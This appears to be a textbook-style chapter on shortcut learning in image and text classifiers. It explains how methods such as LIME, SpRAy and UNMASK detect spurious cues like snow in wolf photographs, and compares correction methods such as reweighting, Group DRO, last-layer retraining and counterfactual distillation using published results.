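In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) confirmed by intervention that their classifier recognised horses by a tag in the corner of the picture. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting it out made the classifier's evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same photographs.

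Adding a cue and removing it can give different results, so both are worth testing. One of the four rules that fitted the wolf photographs was "wolf's shape or snow". Adding snow to a picture of a husky makes this rule mislabel it as a wolf, but removing snow from a picture of a wolf does not change the label. A tester who only removed snow from pictures of wolves would therefore miss the error.

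Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the adding test into a number called the "spurious score". For the wolf classifier it would be

P("wolf" with snow added | not "wolf" without it).

A model counted as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class tested.

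An edit can change more than the tester intended. A pasted husky may have rough edges and the wrong lighting, and the model may react to those instead of the snow. Testers can control for this with a second edit that does similar damage but leaves the cue unchanged. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues compared two sets of pasted backgrounds, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the markers.

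Not every useful test is a clean intervention, and the tests differ in how much the tester must suspect beforehand.

| Test | What the tester must suspect | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove snow | Snow | The answer depends on snow, if a control edit has no such effect |
| Hide everything except the animal | Something outside the animal | The answer depends on the surroundings or on the damage to the picture |
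| Score each group separately | Snow, with labels showing where it occurs | The model does worse on some groups, possibly for another reason |
| Test on data from another source | Nothing in particular | Some of what the model learned doesn't carry over |

Testing a model on data from another source can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but the sources differ in many ways, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it. The test also misses any shortcut that both sources share, such as the chest drains that doctors use at every hospital.

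### How LIME works

LIME performs many small interventions on a single picture, so the user doesn't need to name a suspect first. It needs only the classifier's outputs and therefore works with any type of classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random set of patches greyed out.
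3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which patches are visible, using only a few patches and giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.

The weights in the linear model are the explanation. A large positive weight means that showing the patch raises the probability of the class.

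Let *x* be the original picture, *f* the classifier, *z* an altered copy, and *z*′ a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in that copy. From a set of simple models, LIME chooses the model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + Ω(*g*),

where *L* = Σ *π*ₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² and *π*ₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²).

The loss *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the classifier's outputs. The proximity kernel *π*ₓ gives less weight to copies at a greater distance *D* from the original, and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω, the penalty for complexity, to zero for models with up to *K* patches and to infinity for larger ones, so the user can limit the length of the explanation by choosing *K*. The exact minimum is difficult to find, so LIME first selects *K* patches with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights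 to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

In this invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of a husky in snow a 0.90 probability of being a wolf. The photograph has three patches: snow, head and body. The squared distance is the number of hidden patches, and *σ* is set so that each hidden patch halves a copy's weight.

| Visible patches | Weight of the copy | Probability of "wolf" |
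|---|---|---|
| Snow, head, body | 1 | 0.90 |
| Snow, head | 1/2 | 0.88 |
| Snow, body | 1/2 | 0.96 |
| Head, body | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 0.94 |
| Head | 1/4 | 0.14 |
| Body | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| None | 1/8 | 0.30 |

The linear model that fits these outputs best, including a constant term, is

*g* = 0.21 + 0.76 × snow − 0.08 × head − 0.01 × body.

The weight for snow is a weighted average of the changes that result from showing the snow. These are 0.80 with both other patches visible, 0.74 with only the head, 0.76 with only the body and 0.64 with neither. Weighting them 4:2:2:1 gives an average of 0.76. The head is slight evidence against "wolf", and the body makes almost no difference. If the user allows only one patch (*K* = 1), LIME keeps the snow, still with a weight of 0.76.

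Three patches have only eight combinations, so this example uses them all. A photograph with 50 patches has about 10^15, so LIME has to use a random sample.

LIME can only find causes that hiding patches would reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches explains the label. LIME's linear model may also fit badly if the classifier's behaviour is complicated even close to the original picture. Greying out patches can also distort the result, since a classifier that responds to pale ground might react to the grey.

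### Testing LIME on newsgroup posts

For text, LIME hides words instead of patches. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post that introduces the method, uses the example "I hate this movie". Copies with words removed include "I hate movie" and "I this movie". If the prediction changes mainly when "hate" is removed, LIME gives that word most of the weight.

The blog post also tests one explanation by deleting words from the input. A classifier gave a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME assigned weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message header. Deleting the two words should therefore reduce the probability to about 0.31, and the blog post reports that it did. Running this check on a LIME explanation takes only one more prediction.

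Ribeiro and colleagues used the newsgroup data to test whether explanations help people choose between classifiers. Cleaning the training data had made their classifier less accurate on held-out posts but more accurate on new web pages (69.0%, up from 57.3%). They recruited people online who had no expertise in machine learning and showed them both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with up to six words for each. Most chose the classifier trained on the cleaned data.

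In another experiment, similar recruits marked words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, with new participants in each, the classifiers did much better on web pages the participants had never seen. Each participant took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so improving a classifier took just under 11 minutes of work in total. Removing the headers alone would not have been enough, because the classifier also relied on the names of people who posted often.

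The participants could do this because they knew which words had to do with religion. An explanation is less useful when the user can't tell whether a highlighted feature is relevant, as may happen with an unfamiliar kind of medical scan.

### Sorting a whole dataset by strategy

A reassuring explanation for one picture doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts. Delzer and Bender point out that some pictures don't contain the shortcut, so the attribution maps for those pictures can look sensible even if the model relies on the shortcut in others. A person checking maps one at a time would have to look at a great many.

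Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the attribution maps for a whole dataset by similarity. Each group may represent a different way the model reaches its answer.

The maps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output score and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's share is 6 and the two neurons that feed into it contributed 2 and 1, those two receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the values assigned to the pixels add up to the output score.

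SpRAy then compares the maps. In Delzer and Bender's version, the similarity between maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ is

exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²),

which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The method links each map to its nearest neighbours and looks for clusters in the resulting network of links. A person then examines maps from each cluster and decides whether the model is using a legitimate feature.

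For the horse classifier, SpRAy found four clusters. One focused on the horse and rider and another on hurdles and other surroundings. The other two focused on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

The neural network trained on the same data used a shortcut that nobody had suspected. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. The padding on aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue, and SpRAy revealed a cluster in which the network was using it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through attribution maps for all 20 classes. Changing the padding changed the network's output considerably, which confirmed that the network depended on it. This is one of the best examples of an explanation method finding such a shortcut, though a person still had to work out what the cluster meant.

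Pixel attribution maps can't easily separate cues that occupy the same place, such as a digit's colour and its shape. SpRAy can instead cluster maps from a deeper layer, where the network may represent these cues separately. In a demonstration by Delzer and Bender, half the handwritten zeros were red, and the maps formed one cluster for colour and another for shape.

SpRAy is less helpful if nearly all the pictures in a class contain the shortcut. If every wolf stands in snow, the maps for "wolf" may form a single cluster, with no contrasting group to draw attention to the snow. Delzer and Bender found that the method works poorly when features are complex or counterexamples are very rare.

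### Looking for groups of errors

Another approach is to search for subsets of the data where a model fails, as the radiologist did by reading through missed cases of collapsed lung. Computers can do some of this searching. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a 2022 method by Sohoni and colleagues that clusters examples according to a trained network's internal responses to them. The clusters are only numbered, so someone still has to work out what the examples in each one have in common.

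*ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by examples that have different correct labels but receive the same prediction. If a network labels both a wolf in snow and a husky in snow "wolf", the internal features that the two pictures share may be a shortcut. A second, trained component extracts these features while the original network stays unchanged. Nobody has to label the pictures for snow, but the data must include some huskies in snow, because without such counterexamples the snow rule makes no errors for the method to examine.

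A model may also fail on a subset because the pictures are blurred or the animals are unusually hard to tell apart, so the failure doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. The search suggests a possible shortcut, which an intervention can then test.

### Proposing a clue and then removing it

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, combines these steps for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It also writes short code to detect each pattern, for example by checking whether a sentence contains a negation. UNMASK runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

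A pattern can be associated with a label without the model using it. UNMASK therefore finds examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, like photos of huskies in snow. If the model chooses the associated label more often for these examples than when the pattern is absent, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning relevant to the label. A different language model checks the meaning, and code confirms that the pattern is gone. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the model's probability for the associated label falls significantly after the rewrite.

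The final test can show that a model does not use a feature it was strongly suspected of using. In MNLI, the odds of one label are about ten times as high when the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa turned out to rely on this pattern.

UNMASK also found patterns that a simpler search missed. On online comments labelled for toxicity, a search for the single words most associated with the label produced only insults. UNMASK's patterns included words for six of the eight groups of people the dataset tracks, although it had no access to the list. It missed the other two, male and female.

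Ravuru and Srivastava report that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites preserved the correct label in an audit. But rewriting a sentence can change its length or tone, which may affect the prediction. When patterns occur together, a rewrite removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one of them. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as code, such as a topic or a writing style.

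UNMASK's negative result on film reviews is less convincing. It tested 13 patterns based on sentiment words and found no reliance on any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words are part of what the task measures. But a rewrite that removes "awful" and keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, so a model that only counted negative words might still give the same answer.

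### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also search for a shortcut in a network's internal activity. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for each input. Some of these features correspond to things people can recognise, such as a type of background.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) splits pictures into those with a known shortcut and those without it. It selects the internal features that are more active on average in the first group, switches them off and measures how the model's performance changes. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar test for a text classifier that predicts people's professions. It removes the features most closely tied to a misleading signal, retrains the classifier and tests it on balanced data. If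 accuracy improves, the removed features had probably been causing errors. Both methods require someone to specify the shortcut first.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated this identification for a model trained on CheXpert's chest X-rays. They also emphasise the difference between encoding a concept and relying on it. One may be able to read an applicant's gender from the internal features of a model that screens job applications, but this doesn't show that gender affects its decisions. To test that, one has to change those features and see whether the decision changes. Similarly, a network may detect snow without using it to choose between wolf and husky.

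This distinction matters when looking for where a shortcut begins. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested sound classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar background noise, making predictions from the output of each stage of two networks. Accuracy was already lower with unfamiliar backgrounds when the predictions used only the first stage, and the gap grew to about 10 percentage points by the last. Information about the background is therefore present from the first stage and can mislead a classifier there, but the result doesn't show which parts of the first stage's information the finished network uses.

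### When the explanation changes between runs

Because LIME works from a random sample of altered copies, two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later tests found cases where it was not. *S-LIME* (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction from a breast-cancer classifier 100 times, with 1,000 altered copies and five selected features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's maps of images often change with the random seed and the number of copies.

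LIME's explanation also depends on how far from the example it samples. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data with eight features, only three of which determined the label in any given region. In some regions, LIME mainly selected the features that separated the regions from one another and missed the ones that mattered locally. When it sampled ten times closer to one of the examples, it recovered the correct features. Taking more samples makes repeated runs agree, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen distance.

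Some explanations are stable. Zhang and colleagues also explained a model's classification of a newsgroup post 100 times and got the same three relevant words every time. For a model built to imitate a system that predicts reoffending, the same five features appeared consistently over 50 runs. A user can check for instability by repeating the explanation with different seeds and distances. If "snow" appears every time, random sampling is unlikely to be the reason, but confirming that the model uses snow still requires a direct test.

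### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They took hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images, and trained networks on the altered data. Because they had measured each model's spurious score, they knew which models relied on the cue.

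The study tested three types of explanation. The first was attribution maps, produced by four methods that did not include LIME. The second was TCAV, a concept-based method that measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept the user specifies with examples. The third was influence functions, which rank the training examples that most affected a prediction.

The attribution maps usually highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but they also highlighted it in models that didn't. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared each map with an ideal map highlighting only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, and maps from normal models scored 0.73 to 0.81. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily have concluded that a normal model relied on it.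 The methods also had trouble revealing reliance on blur, even when the cue was known.

When the pictures contained no tag, Adebayo and colleagues found nothing in the maps that would alert a user to a model's reliance on it. For three of the methods, the similarity between maps from models that relied on the tag and maps from normal models was about 0.4 on the dog photographs. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps from two normal models would be.

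TCAV could detect reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but only when the user tested for those cues. The ranked training examples also depended on the user choosing an input that contained the suspected cue.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is one of the attribution methods.

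| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Among those without a warning, explanations lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. But influence functions lowered the normal model's rating by the same amount, which suggests that participants became more sceptical in general. One-point differences may also be unreliable, since warned participants without explanations rated the shortcut model above the normal one.

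These results seem to conflict with the wolf study, where almost all participants mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. But they had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, and the ten photographs they saw included two that the model got wrong in ways that suggested it was relying on snow. It is much easier to identify a visible cue from revealing examples than to find an unknown one.

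Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain useful information that people can't see. They used simple images with an added cue, which was a square, a stripe or noise, and for each one trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. This classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time on explanations from networks it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. With attribution maps, it did well even on some images that didn't contain the cue.

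They also criticised the measures used in the earlier study. In one of their tests, random attribution maps scored 0.965 on the measure for detecting a known shortcut, while ideal maps scored 1. A high score on that measure may therefore not mean that a map is informative.

The reply shows that explanations contain more information than people notice, but it doesn't solve the original problem of finding an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from many networks that already relied on the same cue, so this approach effectively requires knowing the cue in advance. SpRAy's discovery of the aeroplane padding is better evidence that explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut, though one success doesn't show how many other shortcuts the method would miss.

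### An order of checks

A practitioner can begin with cheap checks that generate suspects, then test each suspect directly.

1. Ask the people who collected the data how they did it. List anything that may have differed between the classes, such as the place, date, equipment or source.
2. Label some test cases for each suspect and measure accuracy in every group. Record how many cases each group contains, because a figure based on five photographs is unreliable.
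3. Test the model on data from another source. If accuracy falls sharply, look for further differences between the sources.
4. Search for suspects that aren't on the list. Read through the errors, run an explanation method on correct answers as well as wrong ones, and compare attribution maps across the dataset. Repeat any explanation that involves random sampling.
5. Add and remove each suspected cue while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Make a control edit of the same size, and compare how often the model's answer changes.
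6. If no convincing edit is possible, collect real counterexamples. Ten photographs of huskies in snow would be enough to expose a classifier that labels all of them "wolf", but detecting a difference of a few percentage points could take hundreds.

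## How can a known shortcut be corrected?

Once tests show that a classifier uses snow, the most direct remedy is to change the training photographs. If the developers add huskies in snow and wolves on grass until all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, snow no longer predicts the label, so a rule based on snow is right only half the time.

The Waterbirds dataset shows how much this can help. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and placing them on backgrounds from another. They counted seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, and gave 95% of each kind its usual background. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 over water, and 1,057 waterbirds over water and 56 on land.

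In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made versions of this dataset with different mixtures and trained the same kind of network on each in the ordinary way.

| Training images with the usual background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.4% |
| 95% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 91.9% |

The 95% and 50% versions contain the same birds. The researchers turned one into the other by replacing the backgrounds of about 45% of the images, so the 18-point improvement came from breaking the association.

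Developers who are still collecting data can break an association by randomising the order of the work, as Dietterich advised after his insect project, or by looking for the missing combinations. If the photographs already exist, they can swap the backgrounds, which nearly closed the gap in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. This works better for snow than for a chest drain, because editing the drain out of an X-ray still leaves a lung that doctors have already treated. A hospital would need images of untreated patients instead.

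Developers can also discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, this means keeping 56 images from each group, or 224 of the 4,795 training images, but Kirichenko and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for networks trained on such a subset. Those networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, so the 224 images only had to teach them which features matter. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which negations go with contradictions, the same approach raised worst-group accuracy only to 68.9%, from 65.9% with ordinary training.

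### Reweighting 490, 10, 10 and 490 photographs

Reweighting makes each photograph from a rare group count for more, which balances the groups without discarding any photographs. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, and snow matches the label in 98% of them. Each photograph normally has a weight of 1. To give each group a quarter of the total weight, the developers set each photograph's weight to 250 divided by the size of its group.

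| Group | Photographs | Influence in ordinary training | New weight of each photograph | Influence after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | 490 | 49% | 0.51 | 25% |
| Husky, snow | 10 | 1% | 25 | 25% |
| Wolf, no snow | 10 | 1% | 25 | 25% |
| Husky, no snow | 490 | 49% | 0.51 | 25% |

Reweighting raises the snow rule's error rate from 2% to a weighted 50%, which is no better than chance, so training strongly penalises a model that relies on it.

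But a large network can keep the snow rule and memorise the 20 exceptions. Its error on them is then zero, so multiplying that error by 25 has no effect. Ten photographs are few enough for the network to recognise individually without learning anything about huskies in general.

The logistic regression described earlier shows how this happens. In that model, snow is a feature of size 3, the animal's shape is a feature of size 1, and each photograph has a private feature by which the model can memorise it. At the first step of reweighted training, the snow weight doesn't change, because the photographs that would raise it and those that would lower it have equal influence. Only the shape weight and the private weights grow. The private weights of the 20 counterexamples grow 49 times as fast as those of the other 980 photographs, so the model soon memorises the counterexamples. They then stop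 offsetting the other photographs, which start to increase the snow weight.

With enough training, the model approaches the same maximum-margin classifier with or without reweighting, because that classifier depends on which photographs the model must fit, not on how much each one counts. If the private features have size 30, the snow evidence on a new husky in snow outweighs the shape evidence by almost 5 to 1. Reweighting therefore helps early in training, but the benefit can disappear if training continues until the model fits every training photograph. A strong penalty on large weights preserves the benefit by keeping the solution close to the direction of the first training step.

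### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Reweighting by size assumes that the smallest groups need the most help, but a small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, sets the weights according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Sagawa and colleagues define its goal as finding the model *θ* that minimises

max over groups *g* of *L*_g(*θ*),

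where *L*_g is the average loss on group *g*.

Their algorithm gives each group a weight *q*_g and alternates between two updates. It first multiplies each weight by exp(*η L*_g), where *η* is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then changes the model to reduce the weighted loss, Σ *q*_g *L*_g.

Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, *η* is 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 on each common group and 2 on each rare one. After one update the common groups have weights of 0.14 and the rare ones 0.36. If the losses stay the same, another update makes them 0.07 and 0.43. As the model improves on the rare groups, their weights stop growing. (In practice the algorithm updates the weights from random examples, a little at a time.)

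Group DRO can also fail when a model memorises its training data, because once the loss is zero on every training example, there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that includes few blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
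|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until the network fits the data | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

For Waterbirds, the strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one. Neither restriction helps ordinary training. A network that can't fit every example will make errors, and under ordinary training they fall on the rare groups, which contribute little to the average loss. Group DRO and a restriction therefore have to be used together, so that the network doesn't memorise the examples and the rare groups are still protected.

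Models tend to do worse on new images from small groups than on the training images, so a further adjustment adds *C*/√*n*_g to the loss of a group with *n*_g examples, where the developers choose the constant *C*. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.63 to the loss of a group of 10 photographs and 0.09 to that of a group of 490. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

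Sagawa and colleagues tuned both Group DRO and reweighting by group size. Group DRO did somewhat better on the two image datasets, with worst-group accuracy of 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, Group DRO reached 77.7%, while reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. They also proved that for models with a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, but such a set may not exist for neural networks.

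Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, but the labels can be imprecise. One test on CelebA replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

### Retraining only the last layer

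Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds networks on birds against plain grey to see whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognise birds. The network trained on the 95% mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. Even the network trained without any counterexamples had 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey ones. The networks had learned useful features of the birds, but the background could outweigh them.

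The researchers also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the last layer adds the two kinds of evidence, changing its weights should be enough to correct the balance. Deep feature reweighting does this in three steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep everything before it fixed.
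3. Train a new last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group.

The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's existing features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues trained it separately on each of ten random balanced subsets of the validation data, which had not been used to train the network, and averaged the weights.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy as the main methods stood in 2022, with average accuracy in brackets.

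| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) | 65.9% (82.8%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched Group DRO with much less effort, and it needed group labels only for the validation set. However, it trained on those labelled images, whereas Group DRO used them only to choose settings.

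Last-layer retraining works better when the balanced examples are new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training images, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA. The network also needs suitable features. Without earlier training on ImageNet, last-layer retraining reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, although it still reached 85.0% on CelebA. When the network was trained on ImageNet and only its last layer was trained on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%. Much of the success on Waterbirds therefore comes from features the network learned from ImageNet.

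A network that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the intended feature, or may have learned it but given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated a version of Shah and colleagues' test, with a simple digit in the top half of each image and a harder picture below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recognise the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched and the lower picture was a car or a truck, a new last layer did only about as well as one added to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4% accuracy. The network seems to have learned almost nothing about vehicles, so reweighting its features could not help.

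Even a network with some of the right features may need more than a new last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures raised the share of these cases it classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They train the new classifier on features selected from every layer, and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

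### Penalising the use of snow

Developers who know where the shortcut is can train the network not to use it. In Right for the Right Reasons, someone marks the irrelevant region of each picture, and training adds a penalty whenever an attribution map gives that region a large score. For the wolf classifier, this would penalise reliance on the ground around the animal. The method is less useful if the shortcut overlaps with the animal, as a colour cast would.

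With Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), developers instead look for the shortcut in the network's internal activity. They can find the direction that represents snow by subtracting the average activity for huskies without snow from the average for huskies in snow. They use a single class because comparing snowy with snowless pictures from the whole dataset would mostly contrast wolves with huskies.

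The projective version, P-ClArC, then gives every picture the same amount of activity in that direction. If *a* is the activity for a picture, *v* the snow direction scaled to length 1 and *z* the average activity for pictures without snow, it replaces *a* with

*a* − *v*(*v*·(*a* − *z*)).

For example, suppose the activity consists of two numbers and the first represents snow. If *a* = (5, 2) and *z* = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). The snow value becomes that of a typical picture without snow, and the other value stays the same.

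Another version, RR-ClArC, uses training to make the network's score less sensitive to the snow direction, instead of editing the activity. It adds a penalty of *λ*(∇*s*·*v*)² to the loss, where ∇*s*·*v* is the rate at which the score *s* changes as activity increases in the snow direction *v*. The penalty is zero when a small change in that direction doesn't affect the score.

Both versions depend on an accurate direction. If the only huskies in snow have pale fur, the direction will partly represent fur, and suppressing that direction may remove information about the animal. P-ClArC also removes the direction from every class, including any for which it is legitimate evidence.

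### Generating the missing photographs

Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates counterexamples and has a teacher label them. A generator changes a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. If the classifier relies on snow, the generator would probably change its answer for a husky on grass to "wolf" by adding snow and leaving the dog alone. A teacher who knows the animals sees that the picture still shows a husky, so the method adds it to the training data with the label "husky". If the generator changes the animal itself into a wolf, the teacher accepts the change, and the method discards the picture because it reveals no error.

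The classifier's mistakes determine which pictures the method makes. It could turn the 490 pictures of huskies on grass into hundreds of pictures of huskies in snow, far more varied than the original ten. The developers then retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset and can repeat the process.

The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images by removing noise. It keeps the edited pictures close to real ones. Without it, the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer is often a pattern of faint noise that means nothing to a person.

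The first version, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), collected a person's judgements through buttons on a web page. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) also uses an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that human feedback becomes impractical for thousands of images. They measure "feedback accuracy", the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts, to decide when to stop. This avoids relying on validation images that may contain the same shortcut as the training data.

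### A test with eight counterexamples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under much harder conditions than those in Waterbirds. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. Each minority group had eight training and two validation images. In the "symmetric" version, the groups had 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, as in the reweighting example. In the "asymmetric" version, they had 250, 250, 490 and 10, so only one group was rare.

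The simplest task is to judge whether a small square is dark or bright when the background's brightness usually matches the answer. In three others, the shortcuts are the opacity of a watermark (for smiling faces), gender (for blond hair) and the colour cast of images from two hospitals (for cancer in tissue samples). The last dataset has 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries, where a follicle's size is a natural but unreliable clue to its stage of growth. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images. Methods that need group labels used the true ones.

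| Task | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
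| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Cancer, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that counterfactual distillation was the most consistently effective method. They base this mainly on the average of the four groups' accuracies, where it came first in six of nine cases. They also used this average to choose settings for the other methods. By worst-group accuracy, counterfactual distillation came first in four cases, RR-ClArC in three, and Group DRO and last-layer retraining in one each. The follicle result is weak evidence, because the test set has about 150 images and the lead may amount to only one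 or two of them.

The clearest exception is the asymmetric cancer task, where counterfactual distillation lowered worst-group accuracy while Group DRO raised it by more than 30 points. The generated images looked plausible, and Delzer and Bender, who lacked the expertise to judge whether an edited tissue sample shows cancer, could not work out what had gone wrong.

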